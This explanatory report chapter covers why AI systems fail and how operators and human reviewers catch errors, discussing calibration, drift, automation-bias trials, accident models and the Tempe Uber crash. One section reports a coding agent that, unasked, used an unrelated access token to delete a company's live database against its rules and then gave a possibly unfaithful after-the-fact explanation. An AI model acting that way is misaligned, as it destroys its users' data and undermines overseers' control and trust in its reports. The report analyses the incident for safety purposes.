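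The same experiment also tested confidence. The models abstained more when the instructions required more certainty. But without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. With a 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right.

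Checking whether a model's answers agree can expose errors when the model has no stable answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. The three birthdays would have failed such a check. The check works less well when errors are correlated. In the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, when there is only one. If it were equally likely to give either number, two wrong answers would agree half the time.

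Researchers can also look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. They record its internal activity while it answers questions with known answers, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether each answer is right. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper cites earlier evidence that such activity carries information about factual accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. This evidence suggests that models have at least some internal signal of missing knowledge. But a probe can fail on questions unlike those it was trained on, and its alarms face the same base-rate problem as any others.

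Later training may also weaken the signals. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Even before that stage, a calibrated model could write confident falsehoods. For example, a model can give each of 365 dates about the same small probability and still state one of them as fact.

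### Monitoring when the right answers come late

Once a system is in use, its operators often learn the right answers late or never. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and a carmaker may never learn which signs its cars misread. Operators can still watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data, by comparing recent inputs, labels or confidence scores with those from a period when the system worked well.

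Suppose a fleet of cars reads 1,000 signs a day, and 20% of them normally show a speed limit of 30. Chance alone moves that share by about 1.3 percentage points from day to day, so a shift of more than 4 points probably means something has changed. The cause might be a dirty lens or a faulty software update, but it might equally be a new delivery route through more villages. The monitor detects only the change, so someone has to find out whether it caused errors.

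Some changes don't show up in the data. If a country lowers the default speed limit in towns from 50 to 30, the sign at the edge of town looks the same but means something different. The inputs, labels and confidence scores stay the same, yet every reading of that sign is now wrong, and only newly collected correct answers could reveal the error.

Operators can estimate a model's accuracy from its average confidence, but the estimate is least dependable after the data shifts, when they need it most. For a perfectly calibrated model, average confidence equals expected accuracy, so a fall in average confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 would suggest that the error rate had doubled. But a model calibrated on the old data may be badly calibrated on the new, as with the copies of the eye-disease classifier that looked alike on familiar cameras and differed on a new one.

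Outcomes recorded later can also mislead if the system has influenced them. When a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show the alert as false. Retraining the model on such records would teach it not to raise the kind of alert that worked.

Operators can avoid part of this problem by having people check a random sample of cases, including some that raised no alarm. Checking only flagged cases would never reveal the 10 missed errors among the 9,415 unflagged cases in the earlier example. But the sample has to be large to find errors that rare. Checking 300 of the unflagged cases gives only about a 27% chance of finding one or more.

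## Why failures surprise operators

When a system gives a wrong answer without warning, the operator is often the last check. Operators can't verify every output, so they rely on a mental model, a set of expectations about where the system works and where it doesn't. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) represent the simplest mental model as a function that labels every input "trust" or "don't trust". A failure surprises the operator when the system is wrong on an input labelled "trust".

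Failures surprise operators when the system behaves differently from what they expect. Even frequent errors need not be surprising. If a car's sign reader fails only in fog, the driver soon learns to ignore it in fog. But people expect too much after a few good answers, and a classifier may fail on pictures that people find easy. Operators also pay less attention during a long run of correct output. An update can change which inputs cause errors after the operator has learned the old pattern.

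### What one right answer suggests

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or kept it. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including academic subjects, law and reasoning puzzles.

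Most random pairs of questions didn't lead people to revise their expectations, so the survey increasingly used pairs that seemed likely to. The revisions followed patterns that a small language model trained on the survey could predict with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the earlier answer was right. The model's predictions suggest, for example, that a wrong answer to an easy question lowers expectations for a hard one, while a right answer changes them little.

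Someone who can work out how much of a pay rise a household will spend can nearly always add and subtract, so it is sensible to infer a person's basic skills from their success on harder tasks. But Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got such an economics question right and then failed a line of basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, but got an almost identically worded problem wrong.

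Because of such gaps, a better model can produce more errors in use. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its user knows this. The user gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user reasonably concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it 100 questions on each of the three subjects, and it gets a third of them wrong.

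Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using their small language model to predict what people would expect. If b is the expected chance of a right answer, the expectation scores b when the tested model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. They rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1. A high α suits a cautious user, with α = 99 representing someone who relies on the model only when at least 99% sure it will be right. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight at α = 1 (0.569) but the lowest at α = 99 (0.379), where a much smaller model scored highest (0.392).

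A difference of 0.013, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, is weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that larger models can induce false confidence. With α at 99, the score almost entirely measures people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong. This means people would have given each of the eight models, on average, a roughly 60% chance of answering correctly the questions it got wrong. The evidence is stronger that people were poor at predicting errors by any of the models, large or small.

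These models are now old. Newer ones answer far more such questions, but their ability is still uneven, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed.

### Which pictures people and classifiers get wrong

Operators can anticipate errors more easily if the system struggles with the same cases as they do. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed measuring this with error consistency:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

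Here p_obs is the share of pictures on which a person and a classifier are both right or both wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If each gets 80 of 100 pictures right and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so p_exp is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, p_obs is 0.84 and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, κ is the share of pictures on which one in effect copies the other's success or failure.

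In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on pictures with 17 kinds of distortion. The models' errors matched people's less closely than people's errors matched each other's. Klein and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that this gap holds up, but that many of the differences between models could be chance. Even with 400 pictures, the margin of error on κ, the measure of how well errors match, spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted pictures, κ between people and models is still only 0.15 to 0.45.

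People also differ from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between pairs drawn from ten observers averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

A low κ can result from a difference in accuracy, even when a classifier's errors aren't strange. If a person labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a classifier labels 99 correctly, κ can't exceed 0.08, even if the person also mislabels the one picture that the classifier gets wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) partly attributes the low values in the early work to such differences.

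Some evidence suggests that newer kinds of model make errors more like those people make. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the 2021 pictures by how hard people found them, so that a mild blur and a severe loss of contrast could count as equally difficult. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, matched human errors most consistently across difficulty levels, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

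Closer agreement also has a disadvantage for supervision, because the person misses more of the classifier's errors. In the example where each gets 80 answers right, a person working alone would correctly label 8 of the classifier's 20 errors if κ is 0.5, and 16 if κ is 0. Errors unlike human ones are harder to predict, but easier to recognise if the operator looks at the picture.

### Pictures that split two robust classifiers

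Adversarial training keeps a classifier's label stable under small changes to an image, and some earlier studies suggested that it also brings the classifier closer to human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) by making pictures that two robust classifiers label differently and asking people to choose between the two labels.

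They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with two different types of design. For each picture they chose two of the classifiers, f and g, gave them different target classes A and B, and searched for a picture x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This sum is small only if f labels the picture A with high confidence and g labels it B with high confidence. The search adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates photograph-like pictures, instead of altering pixels directly, so the results contained object-like forms rather than noise. It ran for up to 500 rounds, trying 22 candidates in each and moving towards the better ones.

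The eight classes, which included lion, race car and container ship, gave 56 ways to assign two different target classes to a pair of classifiers. With six pairs of classifiers and three pictures for each assignment, there were 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants recruited online each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two target classes and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each picture was judged by ten people.

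The four classifiers predicted individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target those classifiers. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people gave the same label (45.3% to 54.5%) or when participants said they were certain (48.0% to 52.6%).

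The figures near 50% partly reflect the study's design. On each picture, exactly one of the two targeted classifiers matches a given participant, so the average over the four had to be about 50%. A single classifier could still score much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who chose as one of the classifiers would, with realistic variation between people, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The results from real participants therefore mean that people didn't consistently agree with any one of the four. When the analysis took account of confidence, two of the four showed a weak match with people.

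Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers were not detectably closer to people, though a sample of 17 models is large enough to detect only a strong relationship.

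These results do not show how often a sign-reading model would disagree with a driver. The pictures were generated, and the search kept only those that two classifiers labelled differently. Participants also had to choose one of two labels, even when a picture clearly showed neither. But the results are consistent with how adversarial training works. It constrains a model's labels near natural pictures and does not control where the boundaries fall elsewhere, so a high robustness score does little to help an operator predict where the model will disagree with people.

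### After a thousand correct answers

An operator with a perfect mental model can still miss an error through inattention. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. Those parts include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand get worse at it, and they tend to need manual control in difficult situations.

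Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth suggesting that even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training.

Learned systems fit her argument well. If a car's sign reader misreads 1 sign in 1,000, a driver who passes 50 signs a day will encounter an error every 20 days on average. To catch it, the driver would have to compare the dashboard with the road about 1,000 times. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had this kind of monitoring job.

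Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied a related problem in airline cockpits in the 1990s, which they called automation surprises. An autopilot has many modes, it can change mode without a direct command, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. Pilots then ask what the system is doing and why. Investigators of a 1992 crash near Strasbourg thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the autopilot was in a different mode from the one they assumed. Sarter and Woods blamed automation surprises more on poor feedback from the automation than on careless pilots. Operators of a classifier are worse off than pilots, who can look up an autopilot's modes in a manual, because no manual lists the regions where a classifier fails.

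Too many warnings can dull attention as much as too few events. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in an opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators had to press P to continue. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got into the habit of pressing P. One operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

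### A better model with new errors

An update can invalidate what an operator has learned about an AI system's errors. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Suppose she checks the predictions for all her younger patients and corrects every error among them. In 1,000 cases, she would catch all 50 of the old system's errors but none of the new system's 20.

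The researchers tested this in a game where online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents when they accepted right advice and lost 16 cents when they accepted wrong advice. They could also choose to have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice earned nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

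Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on a subset of the objects it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares. These players earned more than a group with no update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously handled correctly, and they earned less than the group with no update. Always accepting the updated Marvin's advice would have earned an average of 1 cent per object, so these players' lower earnings came from their outdated expectations and the time they needed to revise them.

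Ordinary retraining does little to prevent a model from making new errors on cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They retrained classifiers that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. The AUC rose every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few commercial updates start from a model trained on only 200 examples, so these scores may be unusually low. Adding a penalty for errors on cases the old model got right improved compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

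### Doctors who receive planted errors

A radiologist who examines every image stays active, unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, but may still follow wrong automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice despite evidence against it. Researchers measure it by planting errors in the advice and counting how many professionals follow the wrong advice.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Both groups could also use conventional resources or ignore the AI.

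Reviewers who didn't know which advice each doctor had received scored the doctors' reasoning at an average of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores on those cases by about 28 points.

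The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

An older experiment measured how accurately radiologists with different levels of experience read mammograms when given right and wrong AI suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions to build trust, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The AI was simulated, and its error rate was far higher than that of most products a hospital would buy.

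People may follow bad advice whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whether or not it carried the AI label.

Excessive trust is not universal either. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, however, the participants, mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported less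 trust in them. That study contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI.

### Does a human in the loop catch errors?

Companies and governments often respond to worries about AI errors by promising a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's output or can override it. Studies that plant errors in the output are an imperfect test of this safeguard, because a system's natural errors may occur on cases that people also find hard. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for instance, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. Some of that difference could be because the cases the software got wrong were also harder for the clinicians.

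*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) helps to separate automation bias from shared difficulty, because pathologists in its randomised trial diagnosed cases both with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120. In 93 they gave the model's wrong diagnosis, but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without AI. They switched from right to wrong in only 12. Shared difficulty evidently explained more of the missed errors than automation bias did.

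A person in the loop can also reject correct outputs. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils, then

error rate of the team = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The person lowers the error rate only if they correct more errors than they introduce, that is, if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·s. The pathologists in the trial corrected 26 of the 120 errors the model alone would have made. But the trial's counts imply that they also gave a wrong diagnosis in 366 readings where the model displayed the right one, so the team made 460 errors.

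The AI still helped the pathologists a great deal. With it, 477 wrong diagnoses became right and 32 right ones became wrong. But if the aim of human review is to catch the model's errors, this review failed. The AI could also correct fewer diagnoses and make more of them wrong on slides from an unfamiliar laboratory, where the model's error rate might be much higher.

Trials with language models have had similar results. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI as a first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A 2024 trial found no significant benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

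Human reviewers catch some of a model's errors but not all, and the share they catch depends on the task. They also sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, and as the model improves, they must do this less often for their review to remain worthwhile.

### What people need in order to help

Reviewers add most when they have information that the model lacks or that fails in different ways from the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from other families. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain may be smaller in practice, because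 the other models could well share an error that ChatGPT made by itself, whereas there was no reason for them to share one that researchers had planted.

Reviewers judge more independently if they form their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. But committing early can also make people ignore good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts compared an AI's ratings of lessons with their own. They agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, and noticed 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing planted errors and 17% after seeing correct ratings, so the AI seldom misled or helped them.

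Reviewers need time because checking takes effort. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites earlier research which found that automation bias grows as verification becomes more complex. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. Neither result shows how many more errors a reviewer would catch with a given amount of extra time.

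The best evidence that feedback helps people learn where an AI fails comes from a game by Bansal and colleagues. Players saw the result of every decision and learned where the game's AI, Marvin, failed. They learned simple, stable patterns of failure more easily than random ones. Few real operators see results so quickly. Feedback can also make people trust a system too little. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust collapsed after users saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

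Operators also need the authority to act on their doubts. None of these trials tested this, since the professionals in them were free to reject the AI's advice. In the Therac-25 case, warnings reached people who wouldn't act on them. According to Dickerson, patients developed severe radiation burns, but hospitals dismissed the idea of a machine error and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. By the time investigators found the software flaws, there had been six overdoses, three of them fatal.

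## Failure as a property of the whole system

The Therac-25 overdoses required both faulty software and people who discounted the warnings. Safety researchers studied such combinations long before cars used classifiers, and three of their accounts of how accidents happen are still widely used.

### Three accounts of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make a system prone to accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so mistakes there rarely injure anyone. Perrow held that some accidents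 are unavoidable in a system with both properties, however good its parts and people are. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. The sign reader's tracker is a small example, because it was meant to correct errors but preserved one at the edge of the village.

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as successive slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people at the controls, and others from latent conditions, such as a design or staffing decision that does no harm for years. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the model for treating failure as random. This criticism is fair to the image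 of the slices but less so to Reason, who traced many holes to managers' decisions. One such decision can open holes in several slices at once.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), controllers act on a process and get feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and each works from a process model, its current picture of the situation. For a driver, this is a mental picture, while for a speed-control program it may be a single stored number. An accident happens when the controllers together don't keep the system within safe limits, which is possible even if every component works as specified.

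### Analysing the sign reader with STPA

Leveson and John Thomas developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a STAMP-based method for finding hazards before an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps, which analysts can apply to the sign reader.

They begin with losses, a system boundary and hazards. A loss is an outcome that harms something people value, here a death or an injury. The boundary contains whatever the analysts can influence, which includes the car, its software and the dashboard but not the sun. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. The hazards here are that the car goes too fast for the road (H1) and that it slows sharply where the traffic behind doesn't expect it (H2). Glare is not a hazard because it isn't a state of the system.

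Next, the analysts draw the control structure. The carmaker is at the top and sets the tracker's rules. Below it, the driver and the speed assistance both act on the car. The speed assistance can warn the driver or slow the car, and its feedback is camera frames, map data and the current speed. The driver's feedback is the view of the road and the dashboard. The drawing already shows a gap, because it has no arrow returning the tracker's outvoted frames to the carmaker.

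In the third step, the analysts take each control action and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. A full description names the controller, the action, the way in which it goes wrong, the context and the hazard. For the speed assistance, the list might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Speed warning | Car doing 50 in a 30 zone | H1 |
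| Given when it shouldn't be | Slowing to 30 | Motorway, lorry close behind | H2 |
| Too late | Speed warning | Car already past the first houses | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | Speed warning | Driver still above the limit | H1 |

Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about. The missing warning in the first row has at least five possible causes:

- The classifier misreads five frames in low sun, and the tracker locks 80.
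- The tracker receives two correct readings of 30 and discards them, exactly as its designers specified.
- The planner doesn't consult the map, or the map is out of date.
- The driver takes silence to mean that the car is within the limit.
- The carmaker has no record of outvoted frames, so it never learns that low sun is a problem.

Only the first is a classifier error, and a test score would reflect only that one. The analysts turn each cause into a requirement. For example, two clear readings at close range must release a lock, and the dashboard must indicate uncertainty when the map and camera disagree.

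### Wrong data and wrong inference

Two of the causes on that list, faulty input data and faulty inference, look the same to the driver. An out-of-date map is faulty input data, and the planner may process it perfectly and still use the wrong speed limit. A classifier that reads a clear 30 sign as 80 makes a faulty inference from good data. A rough test is whether a competent person with only the same data could have got the answer right. By this test, glare that hides the digits is an input fault. The error on the overexposed right-of-way sign in the German contest was mainly faulty inference, since people could still recognise the sign.

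A remedy for one fault may not fix the other. A second camera at a different angle might avoid the glare, but if both cameras feed the same classifier, it will misread an unfamiliar typeface in both images. A second classifier might read the typeface but can't recover digits that the camera never recorded. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, flight software pushed the nose down because a sensor gave the wrong angle of attack, so better inference from that one sensor would hardly have helped.

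Harm can also come from a model that predicts the wrong quantity. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Accurate cost records and predictions would not have solved this.

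### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timed record of how the car's software classified the woman.

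| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
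| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the software reported no sensor failure during the trip. The fault was in how the software interpreted their data. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it treated the object as new and discarded those positions. A single position shows no movement, so after most changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough, the software assumed she had the usual goal of that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane is to travel along the lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it tracked them steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

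The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second whenever a hazard required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, so that a false alarm wouldn't make it brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown before hitting the woman at 39 mph.

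Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which was longer than the time left before impact. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also raised this limit, as it did after the crash.

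The car had factory-installed Volvo emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its braking avoided her in 17 and reduced impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

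The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented it. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails.

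It also listed Uber's safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its training prepared operators for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software was not designed to account for them.

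### Which account fits the crash

Perrow's account explains part of what happened. Changing labels erased the tracking history, which looks like an interaction nobody planned for, and 1.2 seconds left no slack. But the situation itself was foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators for it. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is common, and that in many famous disasters people knew the hazards beforehand but organisational and economic pressures kept them from acting.

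Reason's account is closest to the language of the NTSB, which repeatedly refers to "layers of safety redundancy". Uber had removed or weakened several of these layers: the factory braking, the second operator, hard braking in an emergency and the review of video. These holes were connected, though. The engineers could suppress braking because they relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had less reason to watch because she seldom had to intervene, and no one sat beside her any longer to notice her using her phone.

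STAMP explains these connections best. Most parts of the system did what their designers intended, but each controller had a wrong picture of the situation and lacked the feedback to correct it. The software treated the object as stationary and had discarded the positions that would have shown it moving. The operator acted as if the car could cope, and she got no alert when it suspended braking for a second. Her managers relied on her to pay attention and didn't look at the video.

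After the crash, Uber restored much of the missing feedback. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, a second person rode in the car, and a camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Uber also left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

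### A database deleted in nine seconds

When an agent can run commands, its permissions can matter more than its accuracy. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and, without being asked, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

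The model erred by treating the volume as part of staging without checking, and by running a destructive command that its instructions prohibited. Crane also published the agent's "confession", which lists the rules it broke. The model wrote this explanation after the event, and it may not describe what produced the command, so the record of commands is better evidence.

Several conditions outside the model turned this error into a loss. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The command went through without any confirmation. A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deleting the volume also removed the customer's access to its backups. Crane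 had to restore a three-month-old copy while customers whose bookings had disappeared were arriving at rental firms.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Both had reasons to blame the other side. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs.

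A more careful model might never have sent the command, but a token limited to web domains would have stopped it, and a 48-hour delay would have made it reversible, whichever model or employee sent it. Crane complained that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules, failed at the same moment. That is less surprising than it sounds, because both depended on the same model following them.

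### One in 10,000 or one in 200

Suppose two checks each err on 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If the second check repeats half of the first one's errors, both err on 0.01 × 0.5 of cases, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times as often. In general, for two checks with the same error rate p,

P(both err) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example ρ is about 0.49. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the two checks err together once in about 920 cases.

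For small p, the second term is much larger than the first, which limits what better checks can achieve. Halving both error rates cuts the joint rate to a quarter if the errors are independent, but only to about half if ρ stays at 0.49. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and ignore the risk because the result is tiny. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent.

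Two models' errors can be correlated because the models share input data, such as images taken through the same dirty lens, or because they learned the same wrong pattern from similar training data. An attacker can also exploit this correlation, since a picture altered to fool one model often fools another.

### Nine models and about two votes

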